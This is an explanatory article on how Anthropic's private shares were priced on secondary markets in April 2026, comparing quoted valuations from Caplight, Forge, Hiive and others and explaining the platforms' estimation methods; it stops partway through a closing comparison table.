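# Secondary-market prices of Anthropic shares in April 2026

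## How do shares in a private company get a price?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, was private until November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Before then, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, its stock changed hands only in private transactions. Investors had to either put new money into the company at its invitation or buy shares from existing shareholders. Neither kind of deal produces a public price, and in April 2026 the figures for Anthropic's value ranged from $350 billion to $1 trillion.

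Google agreed on April 24 to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, reported a mid-April valuation of $688 billion on Caplight, a platform that trades and tracks private-company shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that other investors were offering Anthropic new money at about $800 billion or more. On April 23, The Next Web (2026) quoted the chief executive of Forge Global, another trading platform, who put the company's value at around $1 trillion. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and comparing them requires knowing what kind of deal is behind each one and how a share price is converted into a company valuation.

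### New shares and existing shares

A private company raises money in a primary round by selling new shares to investors it chooses. Companies usually letter their rounds in order, so Anthropic's Series G in February 2026 followed its Series F in September 2025. The new shares leave each existing holder with a smaller percentage of the company, which the glossary of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), calls dilution.

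In a secondary sale, a holder such as an employee or an early investor sells existing shares to somebody else. The money goes to the holder rather than the company, and the number of shares stays the same. One transaction can include both new and existing shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, covers new shares from the company and existing shares from current stockholders, and states that Anthropic will receive no proceeds from the stockholders' sales.

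Companies organise some secondary sales themselves. In a tender offer, a company lets shareholders, often its staff, sell shares to chosen buyers at a set price. Anthropic was planning one in early February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Zheng and Wilkins (2026), analysts at the data firm PitchBook, put the offer at $5.5 billion in *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch*.

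### Sellers, buyers and the firms between them

Sellers in this market typically want cash before the company goes public or is acquired. Zheng and Wilkins describe two main groups: fund managers who want to secure a profit before their fund's life ends, and employees who need money for expenses such as a wedding or a house. The buyers are wealthy individuals and specialist funds, the largest of which has raised $3.3 billion since 2021. They usually expect to hold the shares for three to five years. Individuals generally have to be "accredited investors" under US rules, which for most people means a net worth above $1 million, not counting the main home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years.

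Buyers and sellers rarely know each other, so firms connect them. A broker looks for a counterparty for a block of shares. A marketplace, such as Hiive or Forge, gathers buying and selling interest from many people in one place. A data provider collects prices from trades and orders and sells them. These categories overlap. The American Bazaar calls Caplight a secondary exchange, while Zheng and Wilkins call it a data provider.

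Many buyers own shares only indirectly, through an interest in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity set up to hold shares in one company. The SPV's name appears on the company's capitalization table, the list of who owns what. SPVs became popular partly because most startups require board approval for a secondary sale. According to Zheng and Wilkins, only the first SPV, the one on the capitalization table, needs that approval. Investors can then trade interests in it or set up a second SPV that invests in it. In the first half of 2026, single-layer SPVs overtook direct share sales by value on Caplight. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, warns in *Know the Risks of Pre-IPO Funds and Potential Fraud* that such holdings can be difficult to value accurately. A quoted price for "Anthropic" may therefore be the price of an interest in an SPV, before the SPV's fees.

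### Why there is no public price

On a stock exchange, thousands of buyers and sellers trade identical shares all day, and anybody can see the last price. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) gives two reasons why private companies are harder to value. The law does not require them to publish financial statements, so outsiders have little to base a valuation on, and their shares have no continuous series of prices. Transfer restrictions add a third difficulty because they can prevent a willing buyer and seller from completing a sale.

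Evidence for prices in this market is thin, especially for a single company in a single month. PitchBook's Zheng and Wilkins estimate that investors traded $90.3 billion to $123.9 billion of existing shares in US startups directly between July 2025 and June 2026, but they could trace only $29.7 billion of that. Tender offers made up $19.1 billion of the traced amount. The remaining $10.6 billion or so came from trades reported by platforms, brokers and data providers, after an adjustment for double reporting. The rest of the estimate comes from a model based on the value of investors' stakes in 65 heavily traded companies. It assumes that a certain share of each stake was for sale, from 1% for recent investors to 30% for those who had held for over ten years. The range is wide mostly because the total depends on whether the model includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

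Platforms see bids, asks and closed trades. A bid is the price a buyer offers, an ask is the price a seller wants, and a closed trade is a completed sale. Suppose a former employee asks $500 for an Anthropic share and the best bid is $440. No sale has happened, and the buyer and seller may never agree, but a platform can use both numbers in a price estimate. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* page says that the company's own estimate, the Forge Price, may rely on very few inputs and may not be a price at which anyone could buy or sell.

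### Preferred and common stock

Investors in a primary round usually receive preferred stock, while staff usually hold common stock. According to the SEC glossary, if a company is sold, common stockholders typically get paid only after lenders and preferred stockholders have received what they are owed.

Forge Global lists Anthropic's Series G stock as non-participating, with a 1.0x liquidation preference and one-for-one conversion into common stock. The preference means that in a sale of the company, an investor who paid $259.14 for a share could claim that amount before common stockholders got anything. Because the stock is non-participating, the investor can either take that fixed sum or convert to common stock and share in the proceeds, but not both. Converting pays more when a company sells for a high price, so the preference protects the investor only when the price is low.

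A preferred share should therefore be worth somewhat more than a common share in the same company, and the difference depends on how likely a bad outcome is. But the usual way to value a private company is to take the price of its newest preferred shares and, as *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* points out, apply it to every other share.

### Pre-money and post-money valuation

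The usual method is a multiplication:

**Implied valuation = price per share × fully diluted share count**

Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the fully diluted count as the number of shares that would exist if all options, warrants, convertible notes and preferred stock became common stock. The count also includes the whole option pool (shares set aside for staff), whether or not the company has granted them yet.

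In an example from the law firm Perkins Coie, the founders of a young company hold 4 million shares and its option pool contains another 2 million, so the fully diluted count is 6 million. An investor agrees to pay $0.50 a share. The pre-money valuation, the company's value before the investment, is therefore 6 million times $0.50, or $3 million. The investor buys 4 million new shares for $2 million. There are now 10 million shares, so the post-money valuation is 10 million times $0.50, or $5 million. The two valuations differ by the $2 million of new cash, and the price per share is the same in both.

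The option pool accounts for a third of the $3 million pre-money valuation in this example. Without the pool, the same price of $0.50 a share gives a pre-money valuation of $2 million. A quoted valuation therefore depends on which shares someone chose to count, and readers seldom see that choice.

Outsiders often have to estimate the share count as well. *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a paper on comparing private companies, lists three ways to get a post-money valuation: take it from a press release, compute it from the issued shares in regulatory filings, or estimate it from the number of shares a company is authorized to issue, with a discount because it may not have issued them all. Forge Global estimates its post-money figures from certificates of incorporation, the charters that companies file with the state.

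### The Series G round of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and GIC (2026) published the same terms that day. The $30 billion included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced earlier. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion.

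The lowest of the April figures comes from the February round's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which is the $380 billion post-money valuation minus the $30 billion of new money. Google's investment used the pre-money valuation, and so did a $5 billion investment from Amazon in the same week, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Both valuations describe one round at one share price, so the difference between them is not a fall in value.

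Anthropic's Series G announcement did not include a price per share. Forge Global lists $259.14 for the two main classes of Series G stock, which together account for about 113 million shares and $29.2 billion of the $30 billion raised. It lists lower prices for two smaller classes: $233.22 for about 2.1 million shares, 10% below the main price, and $20.93 for about 13.3 million shares. Forge does not give a reason for the lower prices. They would be consistent with convertible notes, which are loans that turn into stock at a later round on terms fixed in advance. The $20.93 price also appears in Forge's listings for the rounds before and after this one.

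The headline valuation applies the main price to every share. Applying $20.93, another real price from the same round, would value Anthropic at about $31 billion. That figure would be indefensible, because new investors were paying twelve times as much per share that day.

### From $688 billion to a price per share

Dividing the February valuation of $380 billion by the Series G price of $259.14 a share gives about 1.466 billion shares. If Anthropic still had that many shares in mid-April, Caplight's $688 billion valuation would be about $469 a share, 81% more than Series G investors had paid two months before. With the same number of shares, a valuation of $800 billion would be about $546 a share, and $1 trillion about $682.

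It is not known which count Caplight used, so the $469 is a reconstruction. The count had probably changed by April in any case, since it has risen at every recent round. Applying the same division to the prices and valuations that Forge Global lists gives the following:

| Round | Main price per share | Post-money valuation | Implied share count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | 1.096 billion |
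| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion | 1.298 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion | 1.466 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $965 billion | 1.638 billion |

Dilution makes a company's valuation grow faster than its share price. Between Series E and Series G, Anthropic's valuation rose to 6.2 times its earlier level, while its share price rose to 4.6 times. The price per share is what matters to a buyer, but most April headlines left it out.

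The May count is about 12% above the February one, so an April count 5% or 10% above February's is quite possible. With a higher count, a company value of $688 billion would mean each share was worth less than $469, while a share price of $469 would mean the company was worth more than $688 billion.

| Share count | Price per share at a valuation of $688 billion | Valuation at a price of $469 per share |
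|---|---|---|
| 1.466 billion (February) | $469 | $688 billion |
| 1.540 billion (5% higher) | $447 | $722 billion |
| 1.613 billion (10% higher) | $427 | $757 billion |

Two platforms could therefore see the same trade and publish valuations almost $70 billion apart. Choosing between a bid and an ask can matter just as much. With the February count, the hypothetical $440 bid gives a valuation of $645 billion and the $500 ask gives $733 billion, even though no share has been sold at either price.

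However, different share counts cannot explain the whole gap between Caplight's and Forge's figures. At $469 a share, a $1 trillion valuation would require about 2.13 billion shares, far more than Anthropic had even after its May round. If Forge had used the May count and Caplight the February one, Forge's figure would still come to about $610 a share and Caplight's to about $469.

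## What prices were quoted for Anthropic in April 2026?

Secondary-market valuations of Anthropic in April 2026 ranged from $388 billion to more than $1.2 trillion, with per-share prices converted using the February count of 1.466 billion shares. Almost all the figures were price estimates, bids or asks, and none of the press reports that carried them gives details of a completed sale.

### Caplight's $688 billion

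On April 14, Ben Bergman of Business Insider reported that venture capital firms were offering to invest in Anthropic at valuations of up to $800 billion. Those offers were for new shares. For existing shares, the article cited a Caplight valuation of $688 billion, up 75% in three months, according to The American Bazaar's summary. Reuters said it could not immediately verify Bergman's report in its story *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to US$800 billion valuation*, published by The Standard.

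The 75% rise makes it possible to work out an earlier figure:

**$688 billion ÷ 1.75 = about $393 billion**

Caplight's secondary-market valuation of Anthropic in mid-January was therefore about $393 billion, a month before Anthropic announced its Series G round. That was 12% above the round's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which is the fairer comparison because the new money had not yet arrived in January.

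The price per share may have risen by less than 75%, because new shares may account for part of the increase in the valuation. If Caplight used 1.298 billion shares in January, the count after the Series F round, and 1.466 billion in April, the share price rose 55%, from $303 to $469. If it used the same count on both dates, the share price rose by the full 75%.

### Was the $688 billion a traded price?

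The Next Web calls Caplight an "analytics platform" that tracks activity in private shares. Nine days earlier, The American Bazaar had called it a "secondary exchange", which could easily lead readers to think that $688 billion was the value at which Anthropic shares had last traded, as it would be on a stock exchange.

Other firms in this market also use Caplight's data. PitchBook's Zheng and Wilkins take trading-volume figures from it, and the trading platform Augment uses it for prices. Paul Smalera, who runs Augment's editorial side, published *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* (Smalera, 2026) that spring. A disclosure under the article describes Augment's share prices as "estimates only", drawn from Caplight's data and Augment's own.

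Caplight also collects orders that have not led to a sale. In *Pro Weekly*, a column in the technology publication The Information, Pasricha used Caplight's figures for the dollar value of bids and offers to sell. The Next Web cites a Caplight count of sellers and buyers of OpenAI shares. A company with data on both orders and sales can publish a valuation on a day when nobody trades.

No published account ties the $688 billion to a particular sale, and it was probably an estimate. Caplight had a figure from three months earlier to compare it with, which suggests that the company updates its estimates regularly. Those estimates may well have drawn on completed trades, but there may not have been many. Quartz (2026) quoted Glen Anderson, chief executive of the brokerage Rainmaker Securities, as saying in July that it was "rare to get a trade done because no one's selling". If trades were as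 scarce in April, an estimate for that month must have relied heavily on bids and asks.

### Other quotes from the first half of April

Around April 1, bids on Augment and on Next Round Capital, a firm that arranges sales of private shares, valued Anthropic at about $600 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Shares Surge in Demand as OpenAI Struggles on Secondary Market*. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market* reports that Next Round's founder, Ken Smythe, told Bloomberg that buyers had $2 billion in cash ready for Anthropic shares. At a $600 billion valuation, that would have bought about 4.9 million shares, or a third of 1% of the company. Few April reports put a dollar amount on interest in Anthropic shares, and the $2 billion measures demand, not sales. Neither article makes clear whether all of it was bid at the $600 billion valuation.

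BeInCrypto's *Anthropic’s Tokenized Shares on Jupiter Imply $850 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that shares on the marketplace Hiive "traded above $849" on April 14, the same day as Caplight's figure. With the February share count, $849 a share gives a valuation of about $1.24 trillion, 81% above Caplight's. That gap is much wider than the later headlines about Caplight and Forge would suggest.

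BeInCrypto's word "traded" may be misleading, because the $849 was most likely an estimate. The article reproduces a chart from Hiive, whose charts plot a weighted average of bids, listings, and matches between buyers and sellers. Hiive warns that some matches never become transactions. It also quotes prices "per share/unit", so the average can include interests in funds or SPVs as well as shares.

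The same article covered a crypto token that tracks Anthropic's value, issued by PreStocks and traded through Jupiter, a crypto exchange service. According to BeInCrypto, SPV holdings back the tokens one for one, but token owners have no legal ownership of Anthropic stock. The token cost roughly $122 in October 2025 and about $900 on April 14. Unlike most of the other April figures, this was a price at which people could trade, although only for the token.

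BeInCrypto's headline valuation of $851 billion does not match the token's $900 price. Dividing the valuation by the price gives about 946 million shares, fewer than the 1.096 billion implied by Anthropic's March 2025 round. At the February 2026 share count, $900 a share would value the company at about $1.32 trillion. PreStocks may have used an old share count, or a token may have represented less than one share. In either case, the $851 billion is not evidence for the $800 billion valuation that venture firms were offering at the time, though the figures are close.

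Augment published a percentage rise but no price, so its figure cannot be converted into a valuation. Smalera (2026), in *Power 20 Q1*, reported on April 23 that Anthropic's estimated price on the platform had risen 59.4% in the first quarter and that activity in its shares had nearly tripled. Augment's *Power 20* (2026) gives share prices as estimates for the end of the quarter, so the rise runs to March 31. It is broadly in line with Caplight's 75% rise, which covers a slightly later period, but the agreement is weak evidence because Augment's prices draw partly on Caplight's data.

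Smalera also wrote that Anthropic was now trading at a premium to OpenAI, which he said the secondary market valued at roughly $765 billion. That would put Anthropic above $765 billion by late April, though he did not give a figure for Anthropic.

### The quotes reported on April 23

Business Insider published another report on the subject the following week, which The Next Web summarized on April 23. The best-known figure came from Kelly Rodriques, Forge Global's chief executive, who said the valuation was "hovering around the $1 trillion mark". He did not say whether he based this on trades, orders or an estimate.

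Anderson said that he had just been offered Anthropic shares at a valuation of $960 billion. He said this figure would have been "unthinkable" a month earlier, but competing buyers were now taking the shares within hours. Other outlets described the $960 billion differently. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, wrote that Anderson saw a "bid" at that valuation go to another buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic surpasses biggest rival OpenAI in secondary market valuation* lists it among the offers that venture firms made to Anthropic itself. The Next Web's version, in which the $960 billion was an asking price, makes the most sense because a buyer can lose shares to a rival only if somebody is selling them.

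The $960 billion ask may be the April quote closest to a trade. If a rival buyer accepted it, the two sides agreed on a price, but Anthropic generally still had to approve the transfer of its shares. None of the three accounts reports that the sale closed.

The $1.05 trillion figure was a bid reported by Jesse Leimgruber, the founder of the startup OpenHome, who had bought Anthropic shares on the secondary market. He wrote on X that a "very well-known growth fund" had offered to buy from him at that valuation. He did not name the fund, and the published accounts do not say how many shares it wanted or whether he accepted. As a shareholder, he stood to gain if other people believed the price.

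The highest April 23 figure, $1.15 trillion, was an asking price. Ken Sawyer, a co-founder of the investment firm Saints Capital, said one Anthropic shareholder had been willing to sell at that valuation. There is no sign that anyone bought at that price.

These quotes cannot all have come from one working market. On an exchange, a seller asking for a $960 billion valuation and a buyer bidding $1.05 trillion would trade immediately. Based on the February share count, the seller could have received about $61 more per share from Leimgruber's fund. The two may not have known about each other, or they may have been trading different things, such as shares and SPV interests.

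Tom's Hardware reported that an investor offered on LinkedIn to trade a 14-acre estate for Anthropic shares at a valuation of more than $800 billion. This bid is harder to interpret than a cash offer because its value depends on what the estate was worth.

### Forge's published estimate

The $1 trillion that Rodriques spoke of was about 2.6 times his own company's estimate a week later. Forge Global's *How to invest in Anthropic pre-IPO* gives a Forge Price of $264.57 a share on April 30, for a valuation of $387.97 billion. Dividing the valuation by the price gives 1.466 billion shares, so Forge was still using the February count. The price was only 2% above what Series G investors had paid.

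The Forge Price of $265 a share was a poor guide to what a buyer would have had to pay. Bidders on other platforms had been offering about $409 since the start of the month, and a holder with access to them had no reason to accept less. The Forge Price is an estimate that combines funding rounds, secondary trades and expressions of interest, and it was most likely low because it lagged the market.

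However, it also shows that Rodriques was not quoting his company's published price. His $1 trillion figure must have come from something else, perhaps recent orders or deals that Forge's brokers had seen. Smalera wrote on May 7 of a "$1 trillion print on Forge", and traders normally use "print" to mean a completed trade, but he gave no date, size or share class for such a trade.

### The April quotes by date

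In the table below, figures in italics are conversions that use 1.466 billion shares. The dates are those of the reports, except for the Forge Price, which has its own date.

| Date | Who or what gave the figure | Valuation | Price per share | Type | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About April 1 | Bidders on Next Round and Augment | About $600 billion | *$409* | Bids | The Deep Dive |
| April 14 | Caplight | $688 billion | *$469* | Probably a price estimate | The American Bazaar |
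| April 14 | Hiive | *$1.24 trillion* | Above $849 | Probably a price estimate | BeInCrypto |
| April 14 | PreStocks token | *$1.32 trillion* (published as $851 billion) | About $900 | Market price of a token | BeInCrypto |
| April 23 | Forge's chief executive | About $1 trillion | *$682* | Not stated | The Next Web |
| April 23 | Seller, quoted by Rainmaker's Anderson | $960 billion | *$655* | Ask | The Next Web |
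| April 23 | Growth fund, quoted by Leimgruber | $1.05 trillion | *$716* | Bid | The Next Web |
| April 23 | Shareholder, quoted by Sawyer | $1.15 trillion | *$784* | Ask | The Next Web |
| About April 23 | Investor on LinkedIn | Over $800 billion | *Over $546* | Bid, payable in land | Tom's Hardware |
| April 30 | Forge Price | $387.97 billion | $264.57 | Price estimate | Forge Global |

The table omits figures from two other platforms. Nasdaq Private Market showed an estimate of $283.12 a share, 9% above the Series G price, but dated it February. EquityZen reported only an average across many companies. According to Smalera (2026), its average secondary trade in the first quarter took place at an 8% discount to the company's last funding round, down from 29% at the end of 2025. Anthropic was unusual by comparison, with bids more than 50% above its last round.

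### What the reports leave out

None of the April reports gives the number of Anthropic shares traded at the quoted price or the number of trades. A bid at a $1.05 trillion valuation could have been for a few hundred shares or several million, since the valuation is the price per share multiplied by all the company's shares. The size of the bid matters because a small buyer may pay a price that nobody would pay for a large block.

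The reports do not identify the share class or make clear whether a quote was for shares or for an interest in an SPV. The $960 billion ask and the $1.05 trillion bid could therefore have been for different assets. Most of the reports also omit the price per share.

The April reports also don't reliably show how Anthropic's valuation changed during the month, because none gives two dated April prices from the same platform. Caplight's $688 billion and the $1 trillion from Forge's chief executive appeared nine days apart and suggest a rise of 45%, but comparing Hiive's April 14 price with the one Rodriques described on April 23 would suggest a fall of about a fifth.

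The price probably rose during the month. Anderson said $960 billion would have been unthinkable in March, and bids went from about $600 billion at the start of April to a reported $1.05 trillion three weeks later. Comparing bids with each other is more reliable than comparing Caplight's estimate with Rodriques's remark. But the later bid is a single offer from an unnamed fund, so the bids are better evidence that the price rose than of how much it rose.

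## How do Caplight and other platforms calculate a price?

A platform that publishes a daily price for Anthropic has to work it out from a few trades, some unfilled orders and a funding round that may be months old. Even the price of a completed trade can be out of date by the day the trade closes. Private share sales take 30 to 45 days to complete, according to *Growth Investing in Private Markets* (2022), a blog post by the index provider MSCI. If a sale of Anthropic shares closed on April 14, the buyer and seller probably agreed on the price between February 28 and March 15, at least a month before Caplight's $688 billion valuation appeared in the press.

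Platforms handle old and scarce data differently. Caplight fits a smooth curve to its data, Forge appears to change its inputs as trades age, and Zanbato, a trading platform for banks and brokers, publishes a reliability score alongside its prices. In a fast-rising market, these choices can change a valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The data behind Caplight's MarketPrice

Caplight calls its price estimate MarketPrice and received a US patent, number 12,243,130 B2, on the technology behind it in March 2025. According to Caplight (2025), the patent covers collecting private-market data, generating price estimates and showing them in an interactive display. Its title refers to "interpolated" and "predictive" prices. An interpolated price is an estimate for a date between two known prices. A predictive price extends the series past the last known one, which is harder because,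 as with any estimate for the current day, there is no later data to correct it.

The financial data company Morningstar buys Caplight's prices and merges them with Zanbato's. Morningstar (2026) describes Caplight's method in a set of rules dated April 15, the day after the $688 billion figure was in the news. Caplight uses five kinds of data:

- venture capital funding rounds
- closed secondary trades
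- bids and asks
- "price events", a term Morningstar does not define
- comparable public companies, whose share prices change daily and can suggest how a private company's value has moved since its last trade

Caplight then filters and validates each item, though Morningstar does not describe the tests. These tests matter a great deal when data are scarce. When Caplight launched its data service, it had more than 10,000 transaction data points and prices for 370 companies, according to Private Equity Wire's *Caplight launches private company valuation monitoring platform*. That is about 27 data points for each company with a price, so one wrongly accepted order could visibly affect the price.

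The average transaction in Caplight's data is also small, at $2.5 million. At $469 a share, that would buy about 5,300 Anthropic shares, or 1/275,000 of the company.

### The correction for SPV fees

Many closed trades are for SPV interests, and the buyer's payment may include a fee to the SPV's manager. Morningstar reports that Caplight adjusts closed-trade prices for these fees but does not give the formula.

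In a simple version, the platform would subtract fees from what the buyer paid. Suppose a buyer pays $500 for an interest representing one Anthropic share, including a $25 upfront fee. The share itself cost $475. If a platform used $500 instead, it would overstate the price by about 5% and, with 1.466 billion shares, Anthropic's valuation by about $37 billion.

Some SPV managers also take a share of any eventual profit. That charge is harder to remove because nobody knows its size until the SPV sells its shares. Morningstar mentions adjusting for fees only in closed trades. If Caplight does not also adjust orders, bids and asks for SPV interests enter the calculation with fees included.

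### What a thin plate spline does

After the corrections, Caplight has prices scattered across different dates. It smooths them with methods such as thin plate regression splines. A spline is a curve made of short pieces that join without corners. "Thin plate" refers to a thin metal sheet, which resists bending. If someone pulls the sheet towards a set of scattered points, it settles into a shape that passes near them without sharp bends.

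With time as the only variable, the method chooses the curve *f* that makes this total as small as possible:

**Σ (yᵢ − f(tᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt**

The first term adds up the squared gaps between each observed price *y* and the curve on the same date. The second term measures how much the curve bends. The number λ sets the trade-off between them. If λ is zero, the curve passes through every point, including any unusual trades. If λ is very large, the curve becomes a straight line. The word "regression" means that the calculation builds the curve from fewer basic shapes than there are data points, which makes it faster.

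A straight line has no bend, so it adds nothing to the second term, however steep it is. A spline can therefore follow a steady rise exactly, but it follows an accelerating rise less closely.

### An invented example

The prices below are invented and cover three weeks in which the market for a company's shares rises 50%. Buyers and sellers complete three trades in the first ten days. After that there are only orders, because no seller will accept what buyers are offering.

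| Day | Event | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trade | $400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | Trade | $410 | 1,000 |
| 10 | Trade | $430 | 1,000 |
| 15 | Bid of $470, ask of $510 | $490 (midpoint) | None traded |
| 20 | Bid of $580, ask of $620 | $600 (midpoint) | None traded |

A platform has to publish a price on day 20. The simplest rule takes the last trade, which was at $430. An average weighted by the number of shares gives:

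**(2,000 × $400 + 1,000 × $410 + 1,000 × $430) ÷ 4,000 = $410**

The example calculates the smoothed curve with the formula above, using λ = 1 and measuring time in five-day steps. The curve can use only the three trades and continue in a straight line to day 20, or it can use both the trades and the order midpoints. The last column converts each price into a valuation using Anthropic's February share count.

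| Rule | Price on day 20 | Valuation with 1.466 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all trades, weighted by shares | $410 | $601 billion |
| Last trade | $430 | $630 billion |
| Smoothed curve, trades only | $460 | $674 billion |
| Smoothed curve, trades and orders | $580 | $851 billion |
| Midpoint of the latest bid and ask | $600 | $880 billion |

All five figures come from the same three weeks of data, and the highest is 46% above the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of inputs. Adding the orders raises the smoothed price by $120, while smoothing lowers the latest midpoint by only $20. The $600 figure may not be right either, since nobody has paid it. If the sellers are bluffing, a trade might take place at $580 or not at all.

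### When smoothing lags

The curve in the example ends $20 too low because the price rose faster with each five-day step, by $10, $20, $60 and then $110. The penalty on bending kept the curve from turning upwards fast enough. A larger λ makes the curve stiffer, so it lags further, and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line that ends at $562.

The same formula with λ = 1 gives different results for other price patterns:

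| Prices on days 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | Curve on day 20 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $400, $450, $500, $550, $600 (steady rise) | $600 | None |
| $400, $400, $400, $400, $600 (sudden jump) | $552 | $48 too low |
| $400, $450, $500, $550, $550 (rise stops) | $562 | $12 too high |

A smoothed price can therefore be too low when a rally starts and too high when it ends. An average of past trades, by contrast, is too low throughout any rise, even a steady one, because it always includes older trades at lower prices.

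Smoothing can also change the price for a past date after it has been published, if the platform refits its whole curve to new data. In the sudden-jump case, the curve gives $461 for day 15, although the price that day was $400, because the new data on day 20 raised its estimates for earlier days. It is therefore risky to compare a figure copied down in January with one from April, unless both come from the same version of the curve.

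Outsiders can't tell how much Caplight's estimate lagged in mid-April without knowing how heavily Caplight smooths its price curve and how many recent orders went into the estimate. There are also too few dated bids from April to show whether the price rose steadily or jumped late. Any lag may carry over to Augment's prices, which draw partly on Caplight's data.

### What Caplight publishes with each price

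Caplight's data feed updates every four hours, according to *Caplight*, technical documentation from SEDA, a network that supplies data to blockchain applications. Each entry includes a price per share, an estimated valuation, a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty), the number of days since the last data point, the number of data points in the past six months and the balance between bids and asks.

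A sample entry in the documentation, for an unnamed company, has a price of $15.90 with a standard error of $1.35, or 8.5% of the price. The estimate is based on 12 data points in six months, the latest of them ten days old. If the model is right, the usual rule of thumb is that the true value should lie within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

Press reports quoted the $688 billion valuation without a range, and the standard error for Anthropic in April is not public. If it was also 8.5%, the range would have been roughly $571 billion to $805 billion. Anthropic shares attracted far more interest than those of most private companies, which would narrow the range, but the fast-moving price would widen it.

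### Forge Price

Forge publishes a daily price, called Forge Price, for about 200 late-stage private companies. Forge lists three inputs: secondary trades on its own and other platforms, funding rounds taken from certificates of incorporation, and "indications of interest", which are non-binding bids and asks on Forge. A model ranks the data by source and age. Forge also publishes the last closed trade and a 90-day volume-weighted average of closed trades. It warns that Forge Price often differs from both, for instance when a funding round has closed or orders have moved since the last trade.

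A Forge patent granted in February 2026, *Dynamic caching using temporary checkpoint database tables* (Ng, 2026), gives a more detailed method. It probably describes Forge Price or something close to it, because the inputs are the same three, down to reading round prices from certificates of incorporation. The method depends on the age of the company's newest funding round or trade. The patent offers these periods as an example:

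| Age of the newest round or trade | What the price uses |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | The average of recent trades, the latest round price, or a combination of the two |
| 90 to 180 days | Bids and asks, combined with either the trade average or the round price |
| More than 180 days | Bids and asks only |

This approach makes sense for a company whose shares rarely trade, because new orders are probably a better guide than hard evidence that is seven months old. But it works badly for a company whose value doubles within 90 days of a funding round, because it still counts the round as recent and leaves out the orders.

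Anthropic was in that position in April. On April 30, 77 days after the Series G announcement, Forge Price was still close to the round's main price. If Forge used the 90-day period in the patent's example, bids and asks had no effect on Forge Price that day. They would have begun to affect it after May 13 at the earliest, and any new trade would have delayed that further.

The numbers also fit one variant in Ng's patent, which takes the simple mean of the latest round price and the trade average. The mean of $259.14 and $270.00 is exactly $264.57, so Forge may have combined the Series G price with trades at an average of $270, although the round number could be a coincidence. Either way, the patent explains the low price better than a lack of demand on Forge's platform does.

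### How Forge's patent filters orders

Under the same patent, an order has to pass several checks before it can affect a price. Its owner must have changed it recently, for example by raising the amount, and it must be above a minimum size. An ask must also be higher than the best bid. A seller asking less than a buyer is offering should have sold already, so an unsold ask at that price is suspect.

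If the $960 billion ask and the $1.05 trillion bid reported on April 23 had both been on Forge, this last check would have excluded the ask.

Another check removes asks that are too far above a reference price, which is the lower of the average recent trade price and the best bid. This keeps unrealistically high asks from distorting the estimate, but in a fast-rising market it can also remove realistic ones. If recent trades averaged $270, an ask of $655 would be more than twice the reference price and might be removed, even though bidders elsewhere were offering $716.

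The method then takes equal numbers of the lowest asks and highest bids and finds their median. Suppose the two highest bids are $440 and $430, and the two lowest asks are $500 and $510. The median is halfway between $440 and $500, or $470. Including the third-highest bid and the third-lowest ask would not change it. Unless Forge also weights the orders by size, the price depends only on the highest bid and the lowest ask, however many orders are in the book.

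The patent also covers a version in which a machine-learning model sets the weights for rounds, trades and orders. Forge has not publicly disclosed which version it uses.

### Nasdaq Private Market's NPM Price

Nasdaq Private Market draws on the widest range of data. According to its *Data & Intelligence*, the NPM Price combines funding rounds, completed secondary trades, bids and offers, 409A valuations and mutual fund marks, and adjusts for conditions in other financial markets. A 409A valuation is an appraisal of common stock that companies use when granting stock options to staff. A mutual fund mark is the value a fund reports for the shares it holds. Nasdaq Private Market updates the price once each business day and checks for outliers, partly by hand.

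The extra data help when a company has few trades, since a fund may report a value for its shares even in a quarter with no sales. But appraisals and fund marks are usually slow to change, so including them can hold an estimate down during a rally. Nasdaq Private Market does not publish the weights it gives these inputs or a rule for companies with little data, although its website calls the method "white-box", meaning that users can see how it works.

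The betting site Polymarket uses the NPM Price to settle contracts on whether a private company's valuation will pass a given level by a given date. Gamblers can therefore win or lose money on an estimate, even if no shares have sold at that price.

### Zanbato's ZX Index

Zanbato uses only trades and orders. According to Morningstar, its ZX Index Value combines the prices of completed trades with current bids and asks, and accounts for the size of each transaction. Because the index leaves out funding rounds, an old round cannot directly hold the estimate down, although buyers and sellers may still consider its price when they place orders.

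Because trading data can be thin, Zanbato publishes a robustness score from 1 to 10. The score rises with the number and volume of trades and falls when trades are old, when bids and asks are far apart, or when orders are mostly on one side of the market. According to MSCI, a score of 3 or more indicates an order book but possibly no recent trade, while 6 or more indicates a deep order book and a recent trade. In October 2022, only about half of the 200 or so most active companies on the platform scored at least 3.

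Anthropic's score for April 2026 is not public. It may have been lower than the company's fame would suggest, because brokers described many buyers and few sellers, and Zanbato lowers a company's score for that imbalance.

The four estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Main inputs | Updates | Treatment of thin data | Described by |
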